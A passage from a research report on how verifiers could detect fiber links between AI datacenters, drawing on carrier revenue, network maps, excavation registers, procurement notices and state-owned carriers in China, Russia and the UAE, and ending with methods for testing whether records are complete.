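Revenue is unreliable evidence that capacity is being used, though it seems better than a press release, since a customer presumably wouldn't pay for a link it didn't want. During the telecom boom around 2000, carriers had laid far more fiber than their customers needed, and some kept their sales growing by selling capacity to each other.

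Suppose two carriers each sell the other a 20-year IRU for $100 million. The payments cancel out, so neither carrier needs to spend any cash on net. If each recognizes its whole sale immediately, it reports $100 million of revenue in the first year but only $5 million of expense, because it records its purchase as an asset and spreads the cost over 20 years. Both carriers appear to be growing quickly, even if neither ever lights the fiber it bought.

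Qwest and Global Crossing were among the carriers that made such deals. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. In 2004 the SEC accused Qwest of fraudulently recognizing more than $3.8 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2002, partly from one-time sales of IRUs. The total included swaps and other practices. Qwest paid $250 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations. The IRUs could be genuine rights to real fiber, but the reported revenue was a very poor measure of how much anyone used the fiber.

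Swaps can also have an ordinary purpose, such as extending each carrier's network without digging a second trench. In a contract held by Law Insider, two regional carriers, Norlight and US Xchange, agreed to exchange fibers in their networks in and around Illinois, Indiana and Michigan. WorldCom gave Qwest a conduit as part of their 1996 deal. Exchanges like these may involve little or no cash, so a verifier who searches only for large payments could miss a real link.

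For an AI site, the more likely mistake today is to treat a large contract as proof that the link is heavily used. A developer may buy more strands than it needs because adding them later is expensive, or reserve a route for a datacenter that it never finishes. The carrier would book the revenue in either case. A verifier who finds such a contract should look for orders for the equipment that lights the fiber, and for power and space at the amplifier sites along the route.

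## Network maps

A carrier's as-built drawings show exactly where a cable runs, but the carrier and its customers keep them confidential. Other maps are easier to get. Carriers publish some to sell capacity, researchers reconstruct others from public documents, and several countries require network owners to supply location data, mainly so that excavators don't cut the cables.

### Maps that carriers publish

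Carriers publish sales maps to show customers where service is available, but the maps vary widely in detail. *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) used maps from 20 network operators in the United States. Nine, including Comcast's, showed the route of each long-distance line. The other eleven, including Sprint's, showed which cities the operator connected but not the cable routes between them.

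Durairajan and colleagues used some maps that were several years old, because companies rarely abandon a conduit (the tube or trench that holds the cables) once they have built it. A map from 2015 is therefore good evidence for the routes it shows, but it leaves out everything that carriers have built for AI companies since.

Two carriers' maps can also show the same cable. Comcast, for example, used 19,000 miles of fiber from another carrier, Level 3. A verifier who counted such a cable once for each map would overstate the amount of fiber. Private networks lead to an undercount, because an owner with nothing to sell has no reason to publish a map.

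The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes a world map of terrestrial backbone networks, the long-distance lines that connect cities on land. The ITU relies on carriers and governments to supply the data and can't compel private companies to take part. An existing route may therefore be missing from the map simply because nobody reported it.

### How InterTubes reconstructed the American network

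The InterTubes researchers wanted to know how many internet providers would lose service if someone damaged a single conduit. They mapped "long-haul" lines, meaning those that ran at least 30 miles, connected cities of at least 100,000 people, or carried at least two providers. They worked in four steps:

1. They traced the nine detailed maps, which gave them 267 cities and 512 conduits.
2. They checked these routes against public records, such as right-of-way files, environmental impact statements, IRU agreements and press releases. The same records helped them work out which companies used the same conduit.
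3. They added the eleven less detailed maps, provisionally placing each connection along the nearest known right of way, such as a road or railway.
4. They searched the public records again to confirm or correct those placements.

The researchers did much of this work with ordinary web searches. To locate Sprint's line between Los Angeles and San Francisco, they searched for the two cities, "fiber iru" and the names of two carriers. They found an agency filing that listed AT&T, Sprint, CenturyLink, Level 3 and Verizon on the same route. Qwest had started the conduit, and other carriers had pulled their own cables through the parts they bought or leased. A verifier could search for a link between AI datacenters in the same way, though the contracts for newer links are less likely to be public.

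The finished map had 273 cities, 542 conduits and 2,411 links. The link total counts each company's connections separately, so there are more than four links per conduit on average. Ninety percent of the conduits had links from at least two companies, and more than half had links from at least four. Nineteen of the 20 companies used the conduit between Salt Lake City and Denver.

The eleven companies added in step 3 contributed only 30 new conduits. Some of this overlap may come from the method, because placing an uncertain line along the nearest known right of way tends to put it next to other companies' cables. But the documents on particular routes, such as the California filing, show that much of the sharing is real. A developer that buys capacity from three carriers may therefore have all of it in one trench.

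### How the researchers checked the map

As well as using documents, Durairajan and colleagues treated a line as confirmed if several companies' lines followed the same path. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because one company may lease its fiber from another. They also found that most lines followed roads or railways, and that some of the exceptions ran along pipelines. Outside Laurel, Mississippi, a satellite image confirmed a right of way with no road or railway beside it.

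InterTubes also agreed visually with maps from commercial services, each of which typically covered five to seven national operators. However, the researchers couldn't find out where the services got their data and suspected that they used much the same evidence as InterTubes. If so, the agreement does little to confirm either map.

The researchers also used 4.9 million traceroutes from early 2014. A traceroute lists the routers a packet passes through on its way across the internet. A router's name often contains clues to its owner and location, so the team could match many of the packets' paths to conduits and identify companies missing from the map.

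Traceroutes can't map most links between AI sites, because an outsider can't send test packets through a private network. The same problem existed in 1997, when private leased lines in the United States had a total capacity of 330 gigabits per second, compared with 75 for the internet, according to *The Revenge of Distance*, an early study of how vulnerable American networks were to damage. A complete map of internet traffic would therefore have missed most of the capacity in use.

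Durairajan and colleagues acknowledge that their map is incomplete. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018), which reused the data, reports that the paths of 31 conduits were unknown, so the researchers had used straight-line distances instead. These were only 6 percent of the conduits but made up a third of the map's total length, because they were all long and mostly ran east to west. The cables probably follow shorter conduits already on the map, but those could be combined into many different routes. A verifier trying to estimate the signal delay between two distant sites would have the same difficulty.

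Later projects have mainly connected maps of cables with maps of internet traffic. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) describes several. One, iGDB, links internet networks to physical infrastructure along inferred rights of way, and another, Nautilus, matches internet connections to submarine cables. Xaminer combines such a map with a model of natural hazards to estimate what a disaster would disrupt. This work has made it easier to identify the cables the public internet depends on, but it adds little about private links.

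### Registers for excavators and builders

In the Netherlands, anyone who plans to dig with machinery must first notify the Kadaster, the national land registry. Its cable and pipeline information center, KLIC, runs the system under a 2008 law. Network operators must register the location of their cables and pipes. According to a paper from the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the Kadaster informs operators in the area of each request, and they must then supply their location data.

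Scheffer (2026) reports in *KLIC Cables and Pipeline Information Center* that KLIC handles data from about 1,400 public and private network operators. It had more than 11,000 registered users and received 1.14 million requests in 2025. The data aren't open to the public. Users have to identify themselves, may use the data only for the stated purpose, and can request only a limited area at a time.

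A user can also make an "orientation request" before planning any excavation in detail. The Dutch government's data portal, data.overheid.nl, lists public bodies among those who may make one if they need the data for a public task. A Dutch agency with a legal duty to verify a treaty might therefore qualify, but the operators along the route would learn of its requests.

The UK's National Underground Asset Register (NUAR) brings together data on underground pipes and cables in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Excavators hit them about 60,000 times a year, at a cost of £2.4 billion, according to the government consultation *National Underground Asset Register tranche 1* (2025). Collecting the necessary maps from separate owners took an average of six days.

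Participation in NUAR was voluntary at first, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for making it compulsory. By January 2026 the register contained more than 80 percent of known underground assets, according to the Government Digital Service blog post *Towards a comprehensive National Underground Asset Register, integrated into the existing ecosystem* (2026). Openreach had recently added 550,000 kilometers of network data, including ducts, poles, cabinets and underground chambers, according to Ordnance Survey's *Openreach joining NUAR is ‘a giant step forward’*.

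The proposed rules would require only an identifier for each asset, its owner, contact details, the type of asset and its position on a stated coordinate system. The government would encourage owners to add the size, depth and installation date. Neither list includes the number of fibers or the capacity. Owners would have to update the data every 28 days for assets that could injure or kill someone if struck, and every quarter for the rest. Fiber would probably fall into the slower group.

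NUAR's most valuable feature for a verifier is that the duty applies to anyone with a statutory right or a license to put equipment in a street, whether or not they sell telecommunications. An AI company that laid its own cable under a British street should therefore have to add it to the register, even though it would file almost nothing with a telecom regulator. The duty doesn't cover cable on private land, and for leased fiber the register would list the owner, not the company using it.

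Germany's infrastructure atlas helps companies that are building fast broadband networks find existing ducts, masts and fiber they could share. It therefore contains some details that an excavator wouldn't need, including whether a structure is available and how it is currently used, according to the *Fact Sheet Infrastrukturatlas* from Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Users can view locations at scales of up to 1:1,000, at which a millimeter on the map represents a meter on the ground. An owner's underlying data may be less accurate than that.

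The Bundesnetzagentur can order owners of public supply networks to hand over location data they already have. A company's private network probably isn't a public supply network, though it may run through a duct that belongs to one. *Gigabitgrundbuch und Infrastrukturatlas* (2025) mentions "capacities" among the atlas's data. Because the atlas is a register for sharing ducts, the term most likely means room for more cables, not bits per second.

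The United States has no comparable national register. State laws require an excavator to notify a call center, usually by dialing 811, a few working days before digging. The center alerts companies with lines nearby, and each company marks its own lines on the ground, using orange paint or flags for communications cables. The marking crews work from company maps that the excavator never sees, and the paint soon wears off. Durairajan and colleagues note that the FCC's National Broadband Plan recommended collecting better data on ducts and rights of way, and gave Germany as an example. Such data would have spared them much of their search through public records.

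An American verifier may still be able to use the excavators' notices. Each one includes a place, a date and the company doing the work, so a series of them along a road could show that a new cable is being built, though not who will use it.

### The dispute over publishing maps

In 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, built a map of American businesses and the fiber network that connected them. He used only unclassified material from the internet. Blumenfeld (2003) reported in the Washington Post article *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* that government officials wanted to classify the work. Richard Clarke, who had until recently led cyberterrorism policy at the White House, said Gorman should get his grade and then he and his professor should burn the dissertation.

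The objection was to combining the records. One permit or press release about a cable is of little use to a saboteur, but a map built from thousands of them can show which cable to cut to do the most damage. On his map, Gorman could click on a bank in Manhattan and see which communication lines ran into it.

Michael Vatis, a former director of the National Infrastructure Protection Center, acknowledged the risk of exposing a weakness before anyone had fixed it. But he doubted that "security through obscurity" would work. Gorman's method supports that view, since a determined attacker could have collected the same public documents. The map also helped potential victims. When Gorman and his research partner, Laurie Schintler, showed technology executives from large financial firms a single cable that served 25 telecom providers, the executives were alarmed at how much their systems depended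 on one another and decided to hold an exercise simulating an attack.

According to Rappaport's *On the Map*, Gorman eventually published his dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. In 2006 he co-founded a mapping company, and the Department of Homeland Security became one of its main clients. By 2015 the InterTubes researchers were distributing their map through a portal run by the department, although one of its officials had advised against openly distributing Gorman's work. The department had only partly reversed its position, because the InterTubes map shows connections between cities. Gorman's map showed connections between individual businesses, which is more sensitive information and the kind a verifier needs.

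Sabotage has revived the dispute in Europe. In October 2022, someone cut fiber-optic cables that the German railway used for train radio, which stopped trains across northern Germany for about three hours. The following March, the German carriers' association VATM (2023) cited recent attacks on critical infrastructure and called for the government to allow only necessary access to the infrastructure atlas. BREKO, an association of fiber operators, has proposed replacing the central atlas with a decentralized one. The data would presumably stay with the operators, so a thief could no longer steal it all from one place. Each operator would also have more control over what a verifier saw.

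Under current EU rules, companies that want to build fast networks can ask for the type and current use of existing infrastructure and should normally get an answer within ten working days, according to a comparison of EU and German law by BMDS, Germany's digital ministry. But access can be restricted or refused on grounds that include the security of certain buildings.

In the Netherlands, the argument extends to information that is already public. In June 2026, three members of parliament (Van Lanschot, Bühler and Boelsma-Hoekstra, 2026) asked ministers about a report that the defense ministry wanted to take sensitive infrastructure data offline immediately while other ministries were still discussing it. They asked whether officials had noticed the problem in mid-2025 and left the data online. They also suggested that the government should, when in doubt, hide the data first and settle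 the legal questions afterward.

Closing the registers to everyone would also cause damage, because excavators would go back to digging with poor information. The strongest argument for controlled access is that an excavator needs to see only a small area. NUAR's proposed rules could limit some users to squares of 100 or 500 meters a side, and the operator would log every request. Someone who wanted a national map would have to make a very large number of requests, which should stand out in the logs.

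The same limits would hinder a verifier. Covering a route as long as WhiteFiber's 83-kilometer link would take well over a hundred of the larger squares. A verifier would therefore need permission to follow a whole route, preferably without alerting its owner, but the current plan is for NUAR to notify owners of inquiries near their assets. The plan is also to let public bodies use the data for all their functions, with the necessary regulations in place by April 2028.

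Security exemptions are harder to work around. The proposed British rules would let the government leave out assets in certain protected places, or wherever it considered this necessary for the country's safety and interests. Owners could also replace the details of sensitive assets with a marked zone and instructions to contact the owner. These exemptions make sense for protecting a military base, but a government could also use them to conceal a link between two AI sites. Chinese secrecy rules raise the same problem on a larger scale.

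### One route: Portland to Seattle

The table compares four of these maps on the six facts. A dash means the map normally omits the fact or doesn't have to include it.

| Map | Endpoints | Route | Number of fibers | Lit capacity | User | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier's sales map | Usually cities | From a simple line to the exact path | – | – | – | – |
| InterTubes | Cities | Path of the conduit, if known | – | – | Carriers in the conduit, not their customers | Published in 2015, from maps of various ages |
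| NUAR, proposed minimum | – | Position in the street | – | – | Owner of the asset | – |
| German atlas | Some access points and network buildings | Position, at up to 1:1,000 | – | – | Owner or operator | Age of the location data |

InterTubes has unusually good information on the conduit between Portland, Oregon, and Seattle. The map shows 18 carriers in it, and the traceroutes suggested another 13. If a developer has an AI site near each city, the verifier can be confident that a fiber path connects the cities and can ask up to 31 companies about it, though some have merged since 2015.

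The map mostly leaves out local networks, so it doesn't establish that the fiber reaches either site. According to slides that accompany *InterTubes*, the map's 273 cities contain about 2,000 datacenters and shared equipment buildings, an average of seven per city. Even if each of these two cities had only seven, there would be 49 possible pairs of buildings.

The map would look the same whether the developer rented one 400-gigabit wavelength from one of the 31 companies, leased 120 fiber pairs, or had no link at all, and it wouldn't show the developer's name. The 120 pairs, equipped as Epoch AI assumes, would have more than 15,000 times the capacity of the single wavelength.

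The traceroute counts can't establish capacity either. Durairajan and colleagues used them as a rough guide to traffic, and matched 8,094 westbound tests to the Seattle–Portland conduit and 155,774, or 19 times as many, to the one between West Palm Beach and Boca Raton in Florida. The Florida conduit is unlikely to have carried 19 times as much data. The counts depend heavily on where the test computers were and which addresses they probed, and none of the tests would have crossed a developer's private link.

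## Countries with state-owned carriers

The German government and its development bank own more than a quarter of Deutsche Telekom, and the French state and its investment bank own a little less than a quarter of Orange. These stakes hardly affect a verifier's access to records. Both companies compete with carriers that the state doesn't own, and EU law requires governments to keep telecom regulation separate from their shareholdings. Records of a link between two German datacenters are as scattered as those of a link between two American ones.

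A verifier therefore learns more from three other questions: how many bodies hold the records of long-distance fiber, whether the regulator is independent of the carriers, and what outsiders can see. China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) differ from Germany on at least two of these, and also from one another.

### Who may build and lease long-distance fiber in China

Under China's Telecommunications Regulations, a company that provides basic telecom services needs a license from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and the state must own at least 51 percent of it. The ministry's catalog of services includes a category for building network facilities and renting or selling them, which covers dark fiber as well as wavelengths and circuits. A seller of dark fiber therefore can't avoid licensing by choosing its customers one at a time, as it may be able to in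 the United States.

Three state-owned companies, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, run most of China's long-distance network, but other companies lease fiber too. China Broadnet, the national cable television company, has held a facilities license since 2016. The data office of Shanghai's Minhang district budgeted about one million yuan to lease optical cable in 2026. Its procurement document, *区大数据中心光缆租用(2026年运维)项目单一来源采购文件*, lists the local cable television company as the only candidate. The railways and the power grid also have their own networks. A verifier who asked only the three big carriers could miss the last few miles of a link, or a whole route along a power line.

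A privately owned AI developer such as Alibaba can't meet the ownership rule, but it can lease fiber and attach its own equipment, or build a network for its own use. The regulations also put private networks under the ministry's planning, and the builder of a large one needs the ministry's agreement before the project can go through state approval. The ministry may therefore have a file on a long private link that would need no federal telecom filing in the United States.

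These rules may soon change. The government's 2026–2030 plan for the sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), calls for a revised service catalog and for legislation on building and protecting communications infrastructure.

### What the carriers report

China had 74.99 million kilometers of optical cable at the end of 2025, according to the national totals in MIIT's annual statistical report, *2025年我国电信业务总量同比增长9.1%* (2026). Only 1.143 million kilometers, or 1.5 percent, was long-distance cable. The rest ran within local networks or connected customers. The 2025 figures are preliminary, and those for earlier years come from final annual returns.

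The statistics give the length of cable but not the number of strands, the routes or the capacity. A new 2,000-kilometer cable between two AI campuses would add less than 0.2 percent to the long-distance total, too little to detect.

The ministry almost certainly has more detail than it publishes, and it plans to collect more. The sector plan calls for a digital file on each company, automated monitoring of computing facilities and a stronger national system for monitoring network quality.

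The carriers' shares belong to a separate agency that manages state companies, not to MIIT, but both agencies answer to the same cabinet. Senior people also move between the regulator and the carriers, and from one carrier to another. Shang Bing went from vice minister at MIIT to chairman of China Mobile in 2015, and his successor, Yang Jie, had been chairman of China Telecom. This closeness probably helps the ministry get information from the carriers, but it also means that neither side is independent of the state.

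All three carriers are listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, so they also publish figures for investors. Their annual reports divide capital spending into broad categories such as mobile networks and computing. Hong Kong's listing rules also require them to disclose large dealings with their state-owned parent companies. These can include leases of network facilities, but they are usually reported as annual totals. None of these disclosures identifies a route. A carrier may also use its network to link its own datacenters, in which case there may be no sales contract to find. The three carriers had 938,000 datacenter racks for outside customers at the end of 2025, and China Telecom trains its own AI models.

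### What the national computing network records

Since 2022 the Chinese government has been moving computing work from crowded eastern cities to western provinces with more land and power, under a program called East Data, West Computing. The program has eight hubs, including the Beijing region, the Yangtze delta, Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, say that getting computers in different regions to work together is a pressing challenge. 刘, 汪 and colleagues (2025), in *数算融合网络技术发展研究*, a Chinese engineering review, recommend that sites cooperate on a large scale to overcome the shortage of computing power at any single site.

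The sector plan calls for direct fiber links with channels of at least 400 gigabits per second and better long-distance transmission between the hubs. It also projects that China's AI computing capacity will grow from 1,590 exaflops in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030 (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second).

The program creates two kinds of monitoring records, the first of which concerns the network itself. An action plan for connecting computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for officials to choose key performance indicators and track network quality at the national hubs. Such indicators normally include delay and lost data. A measured delay would put an upper limit on the cable's length, as it did for WhiteFiber's link, but it wouldn't show how much capacity a particular customer has.

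The second kind of evidence comes from trading platforms for computing power. Their design, set out in *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, has one national node with regional and industry nodes below it. A company that offers computing power registers with a node and receives a unique code for its resources. A company that offers leased lines can set them up through the node's selection system, which stores network parameters so that customers can choose a path. The lower nodes send monitoring data to the national node. Local branches of the ministry build the systems for codes and monitoring, while companies build the trading systems.

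The government should therefore have a record of any line that a customer bought through a node. But the platforms exist to pool what official documents call "public" computing power, which mainly means capacity offered to others. A developer that connects two of its own datacenters with leased fiber has no obvious need to use the platforms.

The city of Xiamen has published the technical specification for its platform, so it's possible to check which facts the computing centers have to send. Under the specification from 厦门市算力调度服务平台 (2025), each center reports daily on:

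- every AI chip, with its make, model and rated performance
- every customer, with its name, industry and national organization code
- the computing power each customer rents, divided into domestic and Nvidia chips
- 24 hourly readings for each customer, showing what percentage of its processors, memory, storage and network bandwidth it used

Centers must also submit information about their contracts, and the specification lists codes for how customers use the computing power.

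The network figure in the daily report is of limited use because it is a percentage, and the report has no field for the connection's bandwidth or for its other end. The specification's example, 44.5 percent, would be 4.45 gigabits per second on a 10-gigabit line and about 60 terabits per second on a link like WhiteFiber's.

The organization code may be more helpful. If one company rents thousands of chips at two centers, and both groups of chips are busy in the same hours with heavy network use, a verifier has good reason to ask about a link between them. But hourly averages can't show that the two groups exchange data every few seconds, and the customer could run separate jobs at each center.

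### Procurement notices

Chinese law requires state-owned buyers to publish tenders for most large purchases. Some of these notices give quantities that a regulator in a liberalized market would treat as confidential.

Chongming, another district of Shanghai, issued a procurement document for its government office network, *2026年崇明区政务外网链路服务项目采购文件*. It lists eight links of 100 gigabits per second, 56 relay cables and 943 dark fibers, with a price ceiling of 6.8 million yuan for the year. The eight links have a total lit capacity of 800 gigabits per second. If the dark fibers are single strands, they make 471 pairs, which could carry 24 petabits per second at the 51.2 terabits per second per pair that Epoch AI assumes. That is four times the capacity between neighboring sites in Epoch's ten-gigawatt design, and far more than a district government uses.

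Published contracts can also omit basic facts. In *上海市政府采购框架协议采购合同*, the data office of Changning district bought an internet line from China Telecom's Shanghai branch for 200,000 yuan. The contract runs from June 2026 to May 2027. It lists the speed as "600", presumably megabits per second, and the place of service is left blank.

Privately owned AI companies don't have to publish their purchases, so a lease by Alibaba or ByteDance wouldn't normally appear in these notices. The carriers' own purchases are a better starting point, because any large link that a carrier operates needs cable and equipment. However, cable tenders are hard to interpret. Wang's *2025/2026 China Mobile optical cable tender awards released* reports that China Mobile divided an order for 98.8 million fiber kilometers among 14 suppliers. The order is about four times the fiber in Zayo's 8,000-mile program, but most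 of China Mobile's fiber probably went into local networks, which make up nearly all of the cable in China.

### Estimating capacity from one tender

Equipment tenders are more informative because the equipment determines the lit capacity. In late 2023, soon after MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, China Mobile invited bids for a backbone network between provinces. According to 张 (2023), in *400G全光骨干网拉开商用序幕*, it wanted 1,910 optical transport devices and 11,190 line ports of 400 gigabits per second, for about 3.63 billion yuan. These figures are enough for a rough estimate:

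1. A wavelength needs a line port at each end, so 11,190 ports can serve at most 5,595 wavelengths.
2. At 400 gigabits per second each, these carry 2.24 petabits per second in each direction. This is the sum for the whole network.
3. Each time equipment regenerates a wavelength along the way, it takes up two more ports. If every wavelength needed this once, the total would fall to 1.12 petabits per second.
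4. The eight hubs form 28 pairs. If China Mobile divided the wavelengths evenly among them, each pair would have 40 to 80 terabits per second.

The last step assumes an even split only for convenience. A carrier would put more capacity between Beijing and Inner Mongolia than between Guizhou and Gansu, and ordinary internet and business traffic would use much of it.

The total in step 2 is more reliable because it is an upper limit. Even if China Mobile had installed every port between the same two hubs, the link would have little more than a third of the six petabits per second in Epoch's design, so this purchase alone couldn't have created such a link. But Epoch's training run might need only 325 terabits per second if the sites could exchange data while they computed. That takes 813 wavelengths, or 15 percent of the ports. The low-communication version might need only six ports, which no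 one could identify in an order this large.

Huawei's product brochure *全系列400G/800G解决方案* gives figures for what appears to be the same network. Each line can carry 80 wavelengths, or 32 terabits per second, and the links total more than 190,000 kilometers. If the average wavelength runs 1,000 kilometers between ports, the 5,595 wavelengths would fill 37 percent of the available channels, and a typical stretch would carry about 12 terabits per second. A verifier shouldn't rely on the percentage, because Huawei's total may include lines that China Mobile equipped later, but could use the same method to estimate how much capacity a carrier can add without new fiber.

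The reported quantities don't include routes. Suppliers sometimes publish some of the missing details to promote their products. ZTE announced that the first link of China Mobile's new backbone connected Beijing to Inner Mongolia, a region more than 2,000 kilometers across. ZTE (2020) gave a total of more than 53,800 kilometers for an earlier network in 19 provinces. To identify a link between two buildings, a verifier would need the carrier's circuit list.

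A carrier keeps buying equipment, so a verifier has to add up all the tenders since 2023 and subtract the equipment that the carrier has retired. If a later notice gives only a budget, the verifier can estimate the number of ports using the rate from the 2023 tender, about 324,000 yuan per port, including the other equipment in the order. Optical equipment gets cheaper over time, so this estimate would probably be too low.

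### Secrecy and data-security law

Chinese tendering law exempts projects from tendering if they involve national security or state secrets and aren't suitable for open bidding. The purchases a verifier would most like to examine could therefore be missing from the public notices, and even a complete set of those notices wouldn't rule out secret purchases.

The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, sets three levels of classification, which normally last up to 10, 20 and 30 years. It covers secrets in economic development and in science and technology as well as military ones. The revision also added rules for "work secrets", meaning information that isn't a state secret but could do some harm if an official body released it. In a criminal case, the authorities can decide after someone has passed material on whether it was secret, and the penalty for giving state secrets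 to foreigners can be life imprisonment. A carrier's engineer would therefore have good reason to refuse to answer even a simple question about a cable.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 applies even to information that isn't secret. It bars companies in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the government's approval. It's unclear whether an international verification body would count as either. The law lets the Chinese authorities handle foreign requests under treaties that China has joined, so they could approve disclosure, but a carrier can't make that decision itself.

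Separate rules allow a company to send "important data" abroad only after a security assessment. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have notified them or published a list that includes it. The sector plan calls for national standards for identifying important data in telecommunications. If these cover backbone routes and circuit lists, as seems likely, every transfer of such records to a foreign verifier will need an assessment. Narrower standards would leave carriers more freedom to share records, within the limits of the secrecy law.

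### Russia

More companies hold the records in Russia than in China. The state controls Rostelecom, the largest fixed-line carrier, and the state railway owns TransTeleCom, whose cables follow the tracks. MTS and MegaFon, which are privately owned, also have long-distance networks. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, is a federal agency under the digital ministry.

Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019 gave Roskomnadzor unusually broad rights to information. Anyone who owns a communication line across the Russian border has to report the line's purpose and the equipment installed on it. No American or European return requires owners to state a line's purpose in this way. Carriers also have to supply information about their network infrastructure, their traffic routes and the places where they connect to cross-border lines. The same duties apply to companies that run a network for their own use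 if it has an autonomous system number, the identifier a network needs to exchange routes with others on the public internet.

This covers many private networks that a regulator in a liberalized market would miss. But the law's purpose is to let the government control internet traffic and keep the Russian internet running if it is cut off from the rest of the world. If two datacenters inside Russia exchanged training data over a dedicated fiber that is separate from the public internet and has no such number of its own, the owner might have nothing to report.

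In Russia, outsiders can look up who holds a telecom license, but not the network information that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, collects. Company accounts have also become less informative since 2022, because the government now lets many companies withhold financial information that might expose them to sanctions.

### The United Arab Emirates

Two carriers, e& and du, provide nearly all fixed-line service in the UAE. The federal government's investment authority owns 60 percent of e& and about half of du, and a federal authority regulates both. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building a campus near Abu Dhabi that is planned to reach five gigawatts, and OpenAI is among the intended users. If an agreement required the owners to divide such a campus into smaller sites, one of the two carriers would probably provide the fiber between the sites.

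A verifier would thus have only two companies to ask, but few other ways to check their answers. Both publish company-wide totals in their accounts for investors, but neither publishes contracts for individual routes. Physical evidence may also be scarce. Abu Dhabi and Dubai are only about 130 kilometers apart, so a link between them might need just one or two amplifier sites, and a link between two datacenters near the same city might need none.

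Foreign customers are therefore an especially important source of evidence. OpenAI or Microsoft would have its own records of any link it used in the UAE, and the American government could demand them.

### Networks that carriers run for foreign cloud companies

A foreign cloud company without a telecom license has to work through local firms. In China, licensed local companies run the datacenters behind Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Elsewhere, the cloud company may order a managed optical fiber network, the custom-built service that Sant'Anna describes.

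This arrangement produces better records than a lease of dark fiber. The customer's specification has to include the sites, the fiber pairs and the planned capacity, since the carrier can't build the network without them. The carrier then orders the equipment, so the manufacturer's invoices give the number and speed of the ports. The carrier's management software lists the active wavelengths, and its service reports to the customer give the date and length of each failure. These records could cover all six facts if the customer is also the user.

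The carrier knows less if it operates only the fiber and amplifiers and the customer installs the devices that send and receive data. It could still measure how much of the fiber's light spectrum the customer occupied. Huawei's system fits 32 terabits per second into 12 terahertz of spectrum, or about 2.7 bits per second per hertz. On a similar long route, a customer that occupied half the spectrum would send roughly 16 terabits per second down each fiber pair. Shorter routes allow more bits per hertz, so the same measurement would imply a higher capacity.

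The contract may be in a local partner's name, so a search for "Microsoft" in a Chinese carrier's records could miss the link. A verifier should begin with the licensed company that operates each datacenter.

The customer and the equipment maker may both be foreign, in which case each can hold a copy of the main facts outside the host government's control. But a foreign company could face conflicting orders if its home government demanded a specification that the host country treated as secret.

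### Does concentration help?

The table compares the countries on the three questions.

| Country | Who holds the records | Regulator and carriers | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Many carriers, and owners of private networks | No state ownership of the main carriers | Company filings, some contracts, sales maps |
| Germany and France | Many carriers, including one with a large state stake | Regulation separate from the state's shareholding | Company notifications, accounts, some registers under controlled access |
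| China | Three large carriers, some smaller ones, a ministry | Separate agencies of the same government | National totals, accounts, procurement notices |
| Russia | Several state-owned and private carriers, a regulator | Government agency; the state controls the largest carrier | License register, reduced accounts |
| UAE | Two carriers, a regulator | Both federal | Accounts |

The main advantage of concentrated records is that they are easier to collect. The FCC needed answers from about 4,000 respondents for its special access collection, while the Chinese ministry could cover most long-distance fiber by sending the same request to a handful of companies. It wouldn't have to negotiate over the burden in the same way, and the Xiamen specification shows that Chinese authorities can demand detailed daily reports in a single format. This advantage is reduced because each carrier works through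 provincial branches that may keep separate records. China Telecom's Shanghai branch, for instance, signed the Changning contract. Even so, a willing Chinese government could probably assemble a list of links much faster than the American government.

The objection is that the verifier receives only what the government chooses to pass on. In August 2023 China's statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment after the rate reached a record 21.3 percent. When it resumed in January 2024, it used a new definition that left out students, and the rate was much lower. This shows how easily a government can withdraw or redefine an inconvenient series, though it wasn't falsification, since the bureau announced the change and gave reasons for it. Lower levels of government can also mislead the central government. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local officials had inflated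 fiscal figures for several years.

Links are somewhat harder to hide in a liberalized market. The American government can classify a contract, but to hide a commercial link completely it would need help from a private carrier, its customer, and probably lenders and construction firms. In China or the UAE, the state owns the carrier and directs the regulator. One instruction could remove the link from the circuit list, the regulator's data and the procurement notices. The remaining records would still agree, so agreement between a state-owned carrier and its ministry is weak evidence that either is telling the truth.

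State ownership of carriers can help expose a hidden link or help conceal it, depending on who is breaking the agreement. If a Chinese AI company secretly joined two sites against its government's wishes, the telecom ministry would have a better chance of finding the link than the FCC would in a similar American case, because the company would almost certainly have to lease the fiber from a state-owned carrier or get approval to build. If the government itself wanted the link, its control of the carriers would help conceal it. In that case, a verifier should give the official records little weight unless evidence outside the state's control supports them, such as a foreign supplier's invoices or a foreign customer's copy of the design.

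## Testing how complete the records are

A real link can be missing from a government's records because the government removed it or for more ordinary reasons. A verifier who searches and finds nothing therefore needs to know how likely a real link was to appear there. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this for links between AI sites, but a verifier could make one by looking up known links, comparing separate lists and comparing both sides' records of the same transaction.

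### Looking up known links

In the simplest test, the verifier takes links that their owners have confirmed, such as WhiteFiber's, and counts how many appear in each type of record. If 12 of 20 known links appear in a regulator's circuit data, the data include about 60 percent of such links, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent.

The verifier should decide before searching what counts as a match. A contract between the right carrier and the right customer may be for a different route, so it should count only if it identifies both sites. Scoring the six facts separately also helps, because a record may be reliable for endpoints but useless for capacity. If a search finds nothing, the verifier should note the date, the search terms and the files covered so that someone else can repeat it.

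The result will probably be too high, because a link that its owner is happy to publicize is more likely to appear in other records too. For links that someone wants to hide, the 60 percent is better treated as an upper limit.

### The Fairwater link

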